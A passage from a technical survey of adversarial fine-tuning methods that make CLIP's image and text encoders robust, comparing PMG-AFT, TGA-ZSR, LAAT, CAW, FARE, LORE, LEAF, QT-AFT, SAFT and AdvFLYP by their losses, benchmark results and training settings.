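Wang and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 on TinyImageNet at 1/255. Over 16 datasets, including TinyImageNet, their method averaged 31.95% accuracy under ten-step PGD, compared with 26.96% for TeCoA. Its average clean accuracy was 55.71%, compared with 46.99% for TeCoA and 59.98% for the original CLIP. The second encoder made each training epoch about 54% longer.

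The method is named for its guidance from the original model, which mostly helps clean accuracy. In the ablation, this term raised clean accuracy by 11.29 points but robust accuracy by only 1.48. Adding the second term, which matches the encoder's own predictions on clean images, raised robust accuracy by another 3.6 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points.

The choice of target may explain this. The frozen model makes its predictions on the *perturbed* image, and at the start of training the two encoders are identical, so a perturbation that fools one also fools the other. The term then trains the encoder to preserve a wrong prediction. Later perturbations target an encoder that has become more robust, but they can still fool the frozen CLIP model.

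The PGD test was also too weak to measure robustness well, since undefended CLIP kept 17.38% accuracy under it. Under AutoAttack at the same budget, Wang and colleagues measured 1.74% for CLIP, 10.33% for TeCoA and 17.91% for PMG-AFT. The absolute numbers fell sharply, but PMG-AFT's lead over TeCoA grew from 5.0 to 7.6 points. (Many of the accuracies for single datasets are multiples of 1/256 or 1/512, so the samples were probably a few hundred images each. That is enough to detect a lead of this size in an average over 16 datasets.)

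PMG-AFT doesn't remove the dependence on the training classes. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* compares PMG-AFT trained on ImageNet with AdvFLYP, which trains on web images and their captions. Under ten-step PGD at 1/255, PMG-AFT scored 39.42% on ImageNet, against 31.15% for AdvFLYP. But on four datasets that share ImageNet's classes and contain different kinds of image, PMG-AFT averaged slightly less than AdvFLYP, 19.66% against 20.64%. PMG-AFT also beat the original CLIP on clean ImageNet images, which *Finetune Like You Pretrain* takes as a sign that PMG-AFT had memorised something about that dataset.

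### Keeping attention on the object

TGA-ZSR works with what its developers call text-guided attention, a map of how well each part of an image matches a sentence. With f(x)_j for the feature of patch j before pooling, the value of the map at that patch is

$$A(x)_j=\langle f(x)_j,\ \psi(t)\rangle .$$

For ViT-B/32 at 224 pixels this gives a 7 × 7 grid, which is then enlarged to the size of the image and normalised. On clean photographs the map usually highlights the object that the sentence names, and an adversarial perturbation moves the highlighted area elsewhere. TGA-ZSR adds two terms to the classification loss to prevent this. With $A_0$ for the original model's map and D for a distance between maps, the loss is

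$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}(z,y)+a\,D\big(A(z),A_0(x)\big)+b\,D\big(A(x),A_0(x)\big).$$

The term weighted by a moves the map for the perturbed image toward the original model's map for the clean image. The term weighted by b keeps the clean image's map close to the original model's. Unlike PMG-AFT, TGA-ZSR takes both targets from the original model on clean images, so the attack can't corrupt them.

In *Complementary Text-Guided Attention for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2026) found that the original model's map, which serves as the target in their earlier method, TGA-ZSR, sometimes highlights irrelevant parts of an image. Their new version, Comp-TGA, computes a second map from a sentence such as "This is not a photo of a dog", reverses it and combines it with the first. They report that TGA-ZSR improved average robust accuracy across 16 datasets by 9.58% over the previous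 best methods, and Comp-TGA by 11.95%.

### Spreading out the class names

LAAT (language-driven, anchor-based adversarial training) changes the text vectors. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, noticed that CLIP gives all class names similar vectors. With the ViT-B/32 text encoder, the names of CIFAR-100's classes have an average cosine similarity of 0.779. Two vectors this similar are about 39° apart, so an image embedding that exactly matches one only has to rotate about 19° to reach the boundary with the other.

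Li and colleagues therefore spread the vectors out before training.

1. Average the class vectors to find their centre, and measure the angle $\gamma_i$ between the centre and each vector.
2. Multiply every angle by the same factor, chosen so that the largest becomes 90°: $\gamma_i'=90^\circ\cdot\gamma_i/\gamma_{\max}$.
3. Leave each vector's direction around the centre unchanged, so that neighbouring classes stay neighbours.
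4. For new class names at test time, use the centre and the factor from the training classes.

If the farthest vector is 40° from the centre, the factor is 2.25, and a vector at 20° moves to 45°. On CIFAR-100 the average similarity fell from 0.779 to 0.199. LAAT then trains an image model f with normalised outputs against these fixed vectors, using the loss

$$-\log\frac{e^{\langle f(z),\hat a_y\rangle}}{\sum_k e^{\langle f(z),\hat a_k\rangle}}-3\,\langle f(x),f(z)\rangle ,$$

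where $\hat a_k$ is the spread-out vector for class k. The last term rewards similar embeddings for the clean and perturbed image.

Li and colleagues tested the parts of their method on a small convolutional network at 8/255, with five classes per task from a subset of CIFAR-100. Accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 27.91% to 32.71% with the spread-out vectors, to 37.69% with the cross-entropy loss, and to 40.12% with the similarity term. They also trained ViT-B/32 on ImageNet at 8/255. This model's accuracy on ten other datasets averaged about 20% under the same attack at 8/255, compared with about 2% for TeCoA trained at 8/255.

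They suggest that TeCoA may fail against strong perturbations because its class names are closely spaced. The training recipe is probably at least part of the reason. Schlarmann and colleagues' TeCoA-4 used the original, closely spaced vectors and ten attack steps, and kept 31.9% accuracy at 4/255 on datasets other than ImageNet. But it was also a larger encoder at half the perturbation budget, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of the recipe. LAAT also omits the temperature, which in CLIP magnifies small differences between cosine similarities, so close spacing should hurt LAAT more than it hurts TeCoA.

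LAAT also takes only the text vectors from CLIP, and it trains its image model to match the altered versions of those vectors. Its loss doesn't keep the image embeddings near CLIP's, so a developer couldn't simply put the model into a VLM built for CLIP's encoder.

### Concentrating on the images that fool the encoder

Confidence-Aware Weighting (CAW) combines guidance on predictions with guidance on features. Naghavian and Tavassolipour (2025), in *Zero-Shot Robustness of Vision Language Models Via Confidence-Aware Weighting*, use the loss

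$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}(z,y)+6\,\big(1-p_y(z)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z)\,\|\,p_0(x)\big)+3\,\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_0(z)\big\|_2 ,$$

where $\phi_0$ is the frozen original encoder. The factor $1-p_y(z)$ depends on how confident the encoder still is in the correct class. If the attack has left that probability at 0.9, the guidance gets a weight of 0.1, and if the probability has fallen to 0.2, the weight is 0.8. The guidance comes from the original model's prediction on the clean image, which avoids PMG-AFT's problem of copying a fooled model.

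The feature term reintroduces that problem because it compares the two encoders on the perturbed image. When Wang and colleagues replaced prediction matching with similar squared-error-style feature matching in PMG-AFT, robust accuracy fell to 22.90%, below TeCoA's. Feature matching seems to work better as an additional term. In CAW's ablation, the mean of clean and robust accuracy was 37.98% with the classification loss alone, 42.57% with weighted guidance, and 44.28% with the feature term as well.

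### Which gains survive AutoAttack

Naghavian and Tavassolipour published the broadest AutoAttack comparison of these methods. Every encoder is a ViT-B/32 fine-tuned on TinyImageNet, and the perturbation budget is 1/255 in both training and testing. They ran CAW themselves and took the other accuracies from the TGA-ZSR paper. The table adds an average that excludes TinyImageNet, because testing on it isn't zero-shot for encoders trained on it.

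| Method | AutoAttack, all 15 datasets (%) | AutoAttack, without TinyImageNet (%) | Training memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.1 | 0.1 | – |
| TeCoA | 27.2 | 26.7 | 12.9 |
| PMG-AFT | 31.6 | 30.6 | 18.4 |
| TGA-ZSR | 31.6 | 30.4 | 21.2 |
| CAW | 33.5 | 32.3 | 16.0 |

PMG-AFT outperforms TeCoA in both tests, by about four points here and nearly eight in Wang and colleagues' own test. But the absolute scores differ widely, with TeCoA at 27.2% in one test and 10.3% in the other, even though both use the same encoder, training set and budget, and almost the same datasets.

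TGA-ZSR leads PMG-AFT by only 0.08 points over all 15 datasets, and it falls slightly behind without TinyImageNet. In the previous section's AutoAttack comparison at 2/255, it did no better than the original CLIP. Its performance may also depend on its training set. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* reports that the same set-up performs worse when trained on ImageNet instead of TinyImageNet.

CAW has the best score, but its margin of about two points comes from a comparison with other people's published numbers. At least one of those numbers looks odd, because FARE scores 20.3% under AutoAttack and 18.8% under 100-step PGD, although AutoAttack should be the stronger test. CAW's lead also seems to disappear at larger perturbation budgets. Under PGD, it beat PMG-AFT by 1.7 points at 1/255, but by only 0.3 points on average over 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255. If the 1/255 results are the same in both comparisons,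 PMG-AFT must have been slightly ahead on average across the two larger budgets. CAW's better clean accuracy, 53.8% against 47.3%, is a stronger reason to choose it.

Li and colleagues tested LAAT with AutoAttack only on the small network with five classes per task. At 8/255, that network's accuracy under attack was 36.5% on the CIFAR-100 subset and 25.2% on a subset of ImageNet. They tested the ImageNet-trained transformers, which would matter more to someone choosing an encoder, only with 20-step PGD.

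## Unsupervised adversarial fine-tuning that preserves the original embedding

In FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), Schlarmann and colleagues train the image encoder to give a perturbed image the embedding that the original CLIP gave the clean image. Zero-shot classifiers and VLMs built on CLIP already work with those embeddings, so an encoder that reproduces them can replace the original, and the rest of the system needs no retraining. Training requires images, but no labels, class names, captions or text encoder.

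### Training towards the original embedding

1. Copy the encoder. Freeze one copy, φ₀, and train the other, φ.
2. Embed each clean image x with the frozen copy. The result, φ₀(x), is the target.
3. Use PGD to find the perturbed image z, within the budget, whose embedding φ(z) lies furthest from the target.
4. Update φ to bring φ(z) closer to the target, then move on to the next batch.

The loss for one image is

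$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \|\phi(z)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2 .$$

The clean image is one of the permitted choices of z, so the loss is never smaller than the squared distance between the new and old embeddings of the clean image. Lowering the loss therefore limits both the damage from attacks and the drift on clean images. The target is the frozen encoder's embedding of the clean image, so the attack can't corrupt it, whereas it can in PMG-AFT. Euclidean distance also penalizes changes in the embedding's length. In the earlier example, where fine-tuning shrank an embedding from (3, 4) to (0.3, 0.4), TeCoA's loss stayed the same, but FARE's would be at least 20.25.

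Schlarmann and colleagues trained for two epochs on ImageNet with ten PGD steps per image. They report using about 0.2% of CLIP's training compute, and a rough count supports this figure. Two epochs of 1.28 million images, with about eleven encoder passes per image, require 28 million passes, while CLIP's 32 epochs of 400 million images required 12.8 billion.

The fine-tuning loss uses only the class token, although LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the patch tokens. In early experiments, including all tokens took more memory and computation without improving results. A likely reason is that LLaVA takes its patch tokens from the second-to-last layer, and the last layer computes the class token from those same tokens, so it is hard to stabilise the class token without also stabilising them. Because the loss constrains the patch tokens only indirectly, tests of an encoder trained this way should include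 an attack on those tokens.

Schlarmann and colleagues measured how far the embeddings had moved by computing their mean squared distance from the original clean embedding on 500 ImageNet images. They used 100-step APGD at 4/255 as the attack.

| Images | CLIP | TeCoA-2 | FARE-2 | TeCoA-4 | FARE-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.0 | 236.9 | 32.7 | 292.7 | 47.6 |
| Attacked | 903.8 | 301.9 | 103.9 | 335.0 | 81.9 |

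FARE-4 reduced the distance under attack by a factor of eleven. TeCoA moved the embeddings of clean images far from CLIP's, and attacks then increased the distance only moderately. TeCoA's embeddings may therefore be fairly stable in their new positions, but a VLM tuned on CLIP's embeddings was not trained to process them, so the distance is a better test of an encoder's compatibility with existing systems than of its robustness.

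### What the bound on cosine similarity covers

FARE's loss contains no text, so Schlarmann and colleagues proved that an encoder whose image embeddings stay close to CLIP's also keeps similar cosine similarities with text. For any image x and text t,

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_0(x),\psi(t))\big|\le\min\!\left(\frac{2}{\|\phi_0(x)\|_2},\frac{2}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}\right)\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|_2 .$$

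The proof scales all vectors to length 1. The change in cosine similarity can't exceed the distance between the two scaled image embeddings, and by the triangle inequality that distance is at most the right-hand side.

Suppose the original embedding has length 10 and fine-tuning moves it by 1. Then its cosine similarity with any text changes by at most 2/10 × 1 = 0.2, so a caption with a similarity of 0.30 would stay between 0.10 and 0.50. This bound is about twice as large as it needs to be, because a move of 1 rotates a vector of length 10 by at most 5.7°, which changes a cosine by at most about 0.1. Even a change of 0.1 can change the predicted class when two classes have similar scores.

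The theorem compares the two encoders on the same clean image and does not bound how far an attacker can move the embedding. The same algebra works with φ(z) in place of φ(x), but the bound would then need the largest distance over all permitted perturbations, which PGD can underestimate.

The theorem also doesn't limit the drift itself. FARE-2's mean squared drift on clean images is 32.7, a distance of about 5.7. For an embedding of length 10, the bound would then be 1.1, which rules out very little. Measured accuracy is better evidence. On datasets other than ImageNet, FARE-2 lost less than half as much clean accuracy as TeCoA-2.

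### Matching two views without a fixed target

Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, train the encoder to give the clean and perturbed versions of an image similar embeddings. Their setup is siamese, meaning that the same weights process both versions. It combines cosine similarity with a symmetric stop-gradient, and a loss with these parts has the form

$$-\tfrac12\cos\big(\phi(z),\mathrm{sg}[\phi(x)]\big)-\tfrac12\cos\big(\phi(x),\mathrm{sg}[\phi(z)]\big),$$

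where sg[·] means that the training code treats the enclosed vector as a constant when it computes gradients.

A siamese loss can be minimized by collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same vector. Every cosine similarity is then 1, the best possible score, but the vectors carry no information about the images. FARE's loss rules this out because its targets are fixed and differ from image to image.

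The stop-gradient is meant to prevent collapse by moving each embedding towards the other's current position, which is held fixed. But if the two branches are identical, the gradients of the two halves of the loss add up to exactly half the gradient of ordinary cosine similarity, so the stop-gradient changes only the size of the update. Preventing collapse then requires a difference between the branches, such as a small extra network on one of them, or starting with a trained encoder and fine-tuning it only briefly. If the average cosine similarity between *different* images climbs towards 1 during training, the encoder is collapsing.

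As in TeCoA, cosine similarity does not constrain the length of the embedding. Hossain and Imteaj report that Sim-CLIP outperforms earlier robust versions of CLIP in several VLMs, under both targeted and untargeted attacks. Anyone putting Sim-CLIP into an already trained VLM should still compare its embedding lengths with CLIP's.

### Limiting how far clean embeddings may move

Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025) found in *LORE* that FARE's clean accuracy drops sharply early in training despite its fixed target, especially at budgets of 8/255 and 10/255. The encoder is still fragile at that point, so the perturbed embeddings lie far from their targets, and the large corrections also disturb the embeddings of clean images. They tested a penalty on clean drift, $\lambda\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2$, with a fixed weight λ, but every gain in robustness then came with a large loss of clean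 accuracy.

LORE (Lagrangian-optimized robust embeddings) keeps FARE's loss and adds a limit for each image:

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2\ \le\ \rho\,\|\phi_0(x)\|_2^2 .$$

The parameter ρ sets how far a clean embedding may move relative to its own length. With ρ = 0.01, an embedding of length 10 may move by 1, as in the example above. Khodabandeh and colleagues mostly used ρ = 0.1, which allows a move of 32% of the length. They show that the limit keeps every cosine similarity within 2√ρ of its original value, which is 0.2 for ρ = 0.01 but 0.63 for ρ = 0.1. This guarantee is too loose to protect zero-shot classification at the settings they used. The limit is useful in practice because it stops the encoder from moving too far while it is still fragile.

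Gradient descent can't enforce such a limit directly, so LORE uses a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that rises while an image exceeds its limit and falls when it doesn't. The training problem becomes

$$\max_{\omega}\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|\phi(z)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2+\lambda_\omega(x)\big(\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2-\rho\|\phi_0(x)\|_2^2\big)\Big].$$

For an embedding with norm 10 and ρ = 0.1, the allowed squared distance is 10. If the clean embedding's squared distance from the original is 16, the last bracket is +6 and training raises the multiplier. If the squared distance is 4, the bracket is −6 and training lowers the multiplier.

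A small two-layer network with weights ω computes the multiplier from φ₀(x), so each image can have its own. For each batch, LORE finds the perturbed images once, updates the encoder five times and then updates the multiplier network once. Khodabandeh and colleagues also tried a single multiplier for all images, which can enforce the limit only on average. With the single multiplier, clean accuracy was similar but robust accuracy was clearly lower.

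### How much LORE gains over FARE

The largest gains at similar clean accuracy come from encoders trained and tested on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet. With ViT-B/16, LORE-4 reached 71.5% on clean images and 34.7% under attack at 4/255, while FARE-2 reached 70.4% and 8.8%. Part of that difference comes from FARE-2 being trained on smaller perturbations. FARE-4 reached 19.0% under the same attack, but its clean accuracy was only 58.1%.

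The zero-shot results are less conclusive. The table gives average accuracy in percent on the same 13 datasets for ViT-B/32 encoders trained on ImageNet, including the FARE encoders that Schlarmann and colleagues trained themselves.

| Encoder | Trained by | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE-1 | Khodabandeh and colleagues | 60.0 | 35.6 | 17.0 | 1.8 |
| FARE-1 | Schlarmann and colleagues | 60.5 | 38.0 | 20.1 | 2.9 |
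| LORE-1 | Khodabandeh and colleagues | 60.5 | 38.7 | 20.8 | 3.0 |
| FARE-4 | Khodabandeh and colleagues | 44.7 | 37.2 | 30.1 | 18.2 |
| FARE-4 | Schlarmann and colleagues | 48.6 | – | 33.7 | 21.9 |
| LORE-4 | Khodabandeh and colleagues | 50.2 | 42.2 | 35.0 | 22.5 |

LORE-4 scores 5.5 points higher on clean accuracy and 4.3 points higher under attack at 4/255 than the FARE encoder that Khodabandeh and colleagues trained. It beats Schlarmann and colleagues' FARE-4 by 1.6 and 0.6 points. At a training budget of 1/255, LORE and the better of the two FARE encoders have the same clean accuracy and differ by less than a point under attack, which could easily be chance. The results come from two research groups, but both used the first two attacks of AutoAttack, and their averages for the original CLIP differ by only 0.1 points.

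One FARE model may be better than the other because it was trained with more updates. Schlarmann and colleagues used batches of 128 images in total, while the ViT-B/32 LORE runs used 448 per GPU. If the FARE runs compared with LORE also used 448 per GPU, they had far fewer updates than Schlarmann and colleagues' runs over roughly the same number of epochs. LORE partly makes up for this by making five updates per batch, and Khodabandeh and colleagues found that increasing the updates per batch from one to three or five improved both clean and robust accuracy.

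The theory also suggests that optimisation contributes to the robustness gap between LORE and FARE. A limit on drift can only shrink the set of permitted encoders, so the lowest adversarial loss within the limit can't be below the lowest without it. When LORE ends up more robust, FARE must have stopped short of its own optimum, and better training could close some of the gap.

LORE's advantage is more convincing at large budgets, where FARE's early collapse is worst. LORE-8 averaged 41.2% on clean images and 24.2% at 4/255, compared with 31.0% and 18.0% for FARE-8. Schlarmann and colleagues didn't train at 8/255, so their FARE models can't be used to check this comparison. LORE also improved DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text. Which method trained faster depended on the network. To reach 30% robust accuracy at 2/255 on ImageNet-100, ViT-B/16 needed 23 minutes with LORE and 64 with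 FARE, but ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional encoder, needed 60 with LORE and 34 with FARE.

### Extending the idea to text

FARE and LORE change only the image encoder, so the text encoder is as fragile as before when an attacker alters a character in a search query or a sentence to be classified. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) measured this on AG-News, a dataset of news items sorted by topic. When an attacker could change one character, accuracy was 44.7% with the original CLIP ViT-L/14 and 44.5% with a FARE image encoder and the original text encoder.

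Their method, LEAF (Levenshtein efficient adversarial finetuning), applies FARE's loss to the text encoder. With ψ₀ for the original text encoder and S for a sentence, it minimises

$$\max_{S':\,d(S,S')\le k,\ S'\in C(S)}\ \|\psi(S')-\psi_0(S)\|_2^2 .$$

Here d is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sentence into the other. The set C(S) can exclude changes that alter the meaning.

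PGD doesn't work on text because a character can't change by a small fraction. LEAF searches instead.

1. Pick 50 random positions in the sentence and try a space in each.
2. Keep the position where the space moves the embedding furthest from the target.
3. Try 50 random characters there and keep the one that moves it furthest.

Every sentence needs the same number of trials, so a GPU can process a whole batch at once. In a test on ViT-B/32, attacking 128 sentences took 3.2 seconds, compared with 15.2 seconds for the faster version of Charmer, an existing character attack. Accuracy under attack after training was nearly the same, at 59.8% compared with 60.2%.

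LEAF raised accuracy on AG-News from 44.5% to 63.3% (63.2% in the detailed results) under a one-character change. Training on a single random change per sentence raised accuracy by 9.9 points and the full search raised it by 18.7, so the search accounts for about half of the gain. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the encoder only on one-character changes, but it also did better than the other encoders against changes of up to five characters.

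The restriction on meaning, which forbids changes that create a new English word, such as "cat" to "car", also matters for images. Without it, training pulls the embedding of "car" towards that of "cat", and the text vectors of different classes become harder to tell apart. Clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.7% to 65.5% without the restriction, but only to 72.6% with it. Robust accuracy at 2/255 fell from 47.6% to 46.0%. The attack in the AG-News test could create new words, so some of the remaining errors may be sentences whose meaning changed.

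Because both encoders learn to match CLIP's original embeddings, a developer can train them separately and combine them. In a test of searching for COCO photographs by caption, attackers changed two characters in the caption to steer the query towards an unrelated text. The right photograph still came first for 40.2% of queries when both encoders were robust, compared with 30.7% for the original CLIP. Abad Rocamora and colleagues didn't test attacks that change the image and the text together. LEAF is useful for search, filtering and image generation, but it doesn't help LLaVA, which doesn't use CLIP's text encoder.

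### Settings and signs of failure

These settings come from the ablations and training recipes above, most of which used ViT-B/32 or ViT-L/14, so they are a starting point for other encoders.

- Train at 2/255 if clean performance matters most, and at 4/255 if the system has to withstand targeted attacks at that size.
- Use ten PGD steps with a step size of 1/255. Two or three steps can be enough in a training run of hundreds of epochs, but Schlarmann and colleagues kept ten to compensate for having only two.
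- Start with a peak learning rate of 0.00001 and a batch size of 128. Raising the rate to 0.0001 added about five points of robust accuracy on ImageNet but cost 4.2 points of clean accuracy on other datasets.
- Don't spend time tuning weight decay or the distance measure. A tenfold change in weight decay had almost no effect, and neither did replacing squared Euclidean distance with the sum of absolute differences.
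- For LORE, start with ρ = 0.1 and five encoder updates per batch. Khodabandeh and colleagues raised ρ to 0.2 for ViT-B/32 at budgets of 6/255 and above. A larger ρ gives more robustness and less clean accuracy.
- For a text encoder, train on one-character changes with 50 trials per search step, and forbid new words.

Several problems show up before a full robustness test.

- Clean accuracy falls steeply in the first part of training. The budget is probably too large for plain FARE, so lower it or limit the drift as LORE does.
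- Clean embeddings keep drifting. Measure the squared distance from the original embedding on a few hundred held-out images and divide it by the squared length of the original, so that the figure is comparable between encoders. This ratio is the quantity that LORE keeps below ρ.
- Accuracy on ImageNet holds up while accuracy on other datasets falls. The encoder is adapting to its training images, and a lower learning rate may help.
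- Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy at about 50% on a dataset with two classes. LORE-4 scored 50.0% on clean images from the medical dataset PCAM and 50.1% at 2/255, which suggests that it assigned nearly every image to the same class. An attack can't lower the accuracy of a model that ignores the image. At 4/255, PCAM alone contributes 3.7 of the 22.5 points in LORE-4's zero-shot average.

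## Adversarial fine-tuning with captions and richer text

TeCoA trains the image encoder with one short sentence per class, and FARE trains it with no text. An attack on a zero-shot classifier works by making an image match the wrong text, so richer text might be a better guide to the perturbations that matter. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 test this with captions, descriptions of each class or trees of broader categories. The text usually affects both the attack on the training images and the update to the encoder, because both use the same loss.

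### Captions added to FARE's loss

QT-AFT (quality text-guided adversarial fine-tuning), the method in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, keeps FARE's target and adds a caption. Before training, a VLM describes every ImageNet photograph in about 50 words, roughly the most that CLIP's text encoder accepts. With $t_i$ for the caption of image $x_i$ and $z_i$ for the perturbed image, the loss is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\|\phi(z_i)-\phi_0(x_i)\|_2^2-\lambda\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z_i),\psi(t_i))/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\cos(\phi(z_i),\psi(t_j))/\tau}}\right],\qquad \lambda=10.$$

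The first term is FARE's, and the second is the image-to-caption half of CLIP's own loss.

*Quality Text, Robust Vision* measured how different attacks change the cosine similarity between an image and its text, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs. Unmodified images had a similarity of 0.31 with their captions and 0.29 with their class sentences. TeCoA's attack lowered these to 0.20 and 0.12, and FARE's lowered them to 0.16 and 0.17. FARE's attack, which uses no text, therefore damages the match with the caption more than TeCoA's does. QT-AFT's attack lowered the caption similarity to 0.09 and the class similarity to 0.17, the same class similarity as under FARE's attack.

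The table shows what the text adds, measured by average accuracy (%) over 16 datasets other than ImageNet. All the encoders are ViT-B/16, fine-tuned on ImageNet at 4/255 and attacked at 4/255 with AutoAttack's cross-entropy and DLR losses.

| Text added to FARE's loss | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None (FARE) | 50.3 | 22.4 |
| Class name | 49.7 | 23.3 |
| Full caption | 51.6 | 25.8 |
| Caption, nouns only | 51.1 | 25.6 |
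| Caption without adjectives and adverbs | 51.1 | 24.3 |
| Caption without nouns | 49.9 | 23.2 |
| Caption with its words shuffled | 49.9 | 24.0 |

Captions raise robust accuracy by 3.4 points over FARE. Class names alone raise it by 0.9 points, so captions add 2.5 points over class names. This comparison is the cleanest evidence that richer text helps, because the images, budget and FARE term stay the same.

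The evidence about which words help is weaker. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* concludes that adjectives and adverbs matter because removing them lowers the score by 1.5 points. But keeping only the nouns, which also removes adjectives and adverbs, lowers it by only 0.2 points. Differences of about a point may therefore be chance variation between training runs. A simpler explanation is that captions help mostly because they name more of the things in the picture than class labels do.

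*Quality Text, Robust Vision* also reports that removing nouns helps with textures, because accuracy under attack on DTD, a texture dataset, rose from 14.6% to 20.8%. The scores for QT-AFT and its variants on DTD are all multiples of 1/96, so this is probably a difference of six images. (The scores for FARE and TeCoA don't fit that pattern, so those encoders may have faced a different sample.)

QT-AFT's claim to the best clean accuracy is also questionable. It averages 51.6%, against 51.1% for TGA-ZSR, but TGA-ZSR's average includes a score of 15.1% on Caltech101. In the same paper's other tests, TGA-ZSR scores about 79% on that dataset and averages about 56% on clean images. TGA-ZSR is still far less robust than QT-AFT.

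With the larger ViT-L/14, QT-AFT raised clean accuracy across 12 datasets from FARE's 54.5% to 57.2%, but robust accuracy fell from 25.5% to 24.7%. The fall comes from PCAM, where FARE scored 48.0% both with and without the attack, so its predictions, like LORE-4's, probably didn't depend on the image. Without PCAM, QT-AFT's robust accuracy is 0.8 points higher than FARE's, a much narrower lead than on the smaller encoder.

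Captioning also requires extra compute. Captioning ImageNet took about ten days on two A100 GPUs, while fine-tuning ViT-B/16 took ten hours on one. Captioning with a smaller model took three days on one GPU, and the resulting encoder was nearly as robust (25.5%).

### Several descriptions of each class

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, first tested the usual training attack by perturbing photographs of six kinds of animal to match "A photo of a {label}" less well. The attack always lowered the similarity with that sentence, but only 64.8% of the images became less similar to a language model's descriptions of the class. The encoder may therefore learn little about the class itself from a perturbation tailored to one sentence.

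Their method, SAFT, replaces the sentence with descriptions.

1. Ask a language model what each class looks like and collect several answers.
2. Embed the answers and the class name with CLIP's text encoder, and keep the five answers most similar to the name. This is meant to remove false descriptions.
3. Perturb each training image to lower its average similarity with the five descriptions, and train the encoder to raise it again.

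Averaging the similarities is less different from using one sentence than it sounds. Let u be the image embedding and $v_1,\dots,v_M$ the description embeddings, all scaled to length 1. Then

$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\langle u,v_m\rangle=\Big\langle u,\ \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}v_m\Big\rangle .$$

The attack therefore targets only the mean of the descriptions, so it can succeed even if some individual descriptions match the image better than before. SAFT improves the class vectors but doesn't change the form of the loss.

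Zhang and colleagues put these descriptions into TGA-ZSR's loss, so comparing SAFT with TGA-ZSR isolates the effect of the text. They fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on TinyImageNet with a perturbation budget of 1/255 and tested it on 15 other datasets. Clean accuracy rose from 54.6% with TGA-ZSR to 55.3% with SAFT. Robust accuracy at the same budget rose from 31.5% to 35.4% under 100-step PGD, but only from 28.9% to 30.1% under the stronger AutoAttack.

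Robustness varies erratically with the number of descriptions. Averaged over TinyImageNet and three other datasets, robust accuracy under PGD was 47.1% with TGA-ZSR's sentence, 50.3% with one description, 43.9% with three, 53.2% with five and 45.1% with ten. If variety improved robustness, three descriptions should not do worse than TGA-ZSR's sentence. Zhang and colleagues also chose five descriptions using datasets from their main test, which slightly favours SAFT.

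When trained on ImageNet instead, SAFT reached 63.1% accuracy on clean images and 30.8% under PGD, and a version that used descriptions from a multimodal model reached 63.7% and 31.7%. FARE reached 58.3% and 30.9%. The text seems to improve clean accuracy here but have almost no effect on robustness.

Even those robustness figures need checking with AutoAttack. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, TGA-ZSR trained on ImageNet kept 37.9% accuracy under PGD at its training budget of 1/255, but only 0.07% under AutoAttack. SAFT uses the same loss, and Zhang and colleagues tested its ImageNet versions only with PGD. Their ViT-L/14 result, a ten-point lead over FARE, is more doubtful because SAFT's accuracy on three of the datasets is identical to two decimal places with and without the attack, which suggests an error in the test or the table.

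### Continuing CLIP's own training

AdvFLYP, the method in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, changes the images as well as the text. It continues CLIP's original contrastive training on one million image–text pairs from LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, and perturbs the images. The text encoder stays frozen.

In the caption-to-image half of CLIP's loss, changing one image in a batch can make another image's caption match the wrong picture, so the attack has to compute the perturbations for the whole batch jointly. QT-AFT leaves that half out, so it can compute each image's perturbation separately.

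The regularised version adds PMG-AFT's penalty on changes in the predictions and a penalty on changes in the embeddings. For ViT-B/32 trained and tested at 1/255, the averages over 14 datasets are as follows.

| Method | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 51.4 | 32.2 |
| Contrastive loss on ImageNet class names | 51.7 | 31.2 |
| PMG-AFT | 54.3 | 33.9 |
| AdvFLYP | 54.3 | 34.9 |
| AdvFLYP with prediction penalty | 53.9 | 37.4 |
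| AdvFLYP with embedding penalty | 57.5 | 35.0 |
| AdvFLYP with both | 55.8 | 37.7 |

The second row separates the effect of the loss from that of the data by replacing captions with class names. In this setting, the contrastive loss gives slightly less robustness than TeCoA. One reason is that a batch of 256 images from 1,000 classes contains about 33 pairs from the same class, and the loss treats each image's class name as a wrong match for the other image, even though the names are identical. AGFT, another 2026 method, uses soft alignment distributions, which can give several texts partial credit, and a calibration step.

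AdvFLYP's gain must therefore come from the web images, their captions or both. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* also captioned ImageNet with a VLM and trained on the resulting image-caption pairs. This beat the earlier methods, but by less than AdvFLYP did, which suggests that the text and the wider range of images each contribute.

Three training choices matter for anyone who wants to reproduce AdvFLYP.

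- Use batches of at least 256. Smaller ones gave poor clean and robust accuracy. Batches of 512 and 1,024 raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness, perhaps because joint perturbations are harder to compute for more images.
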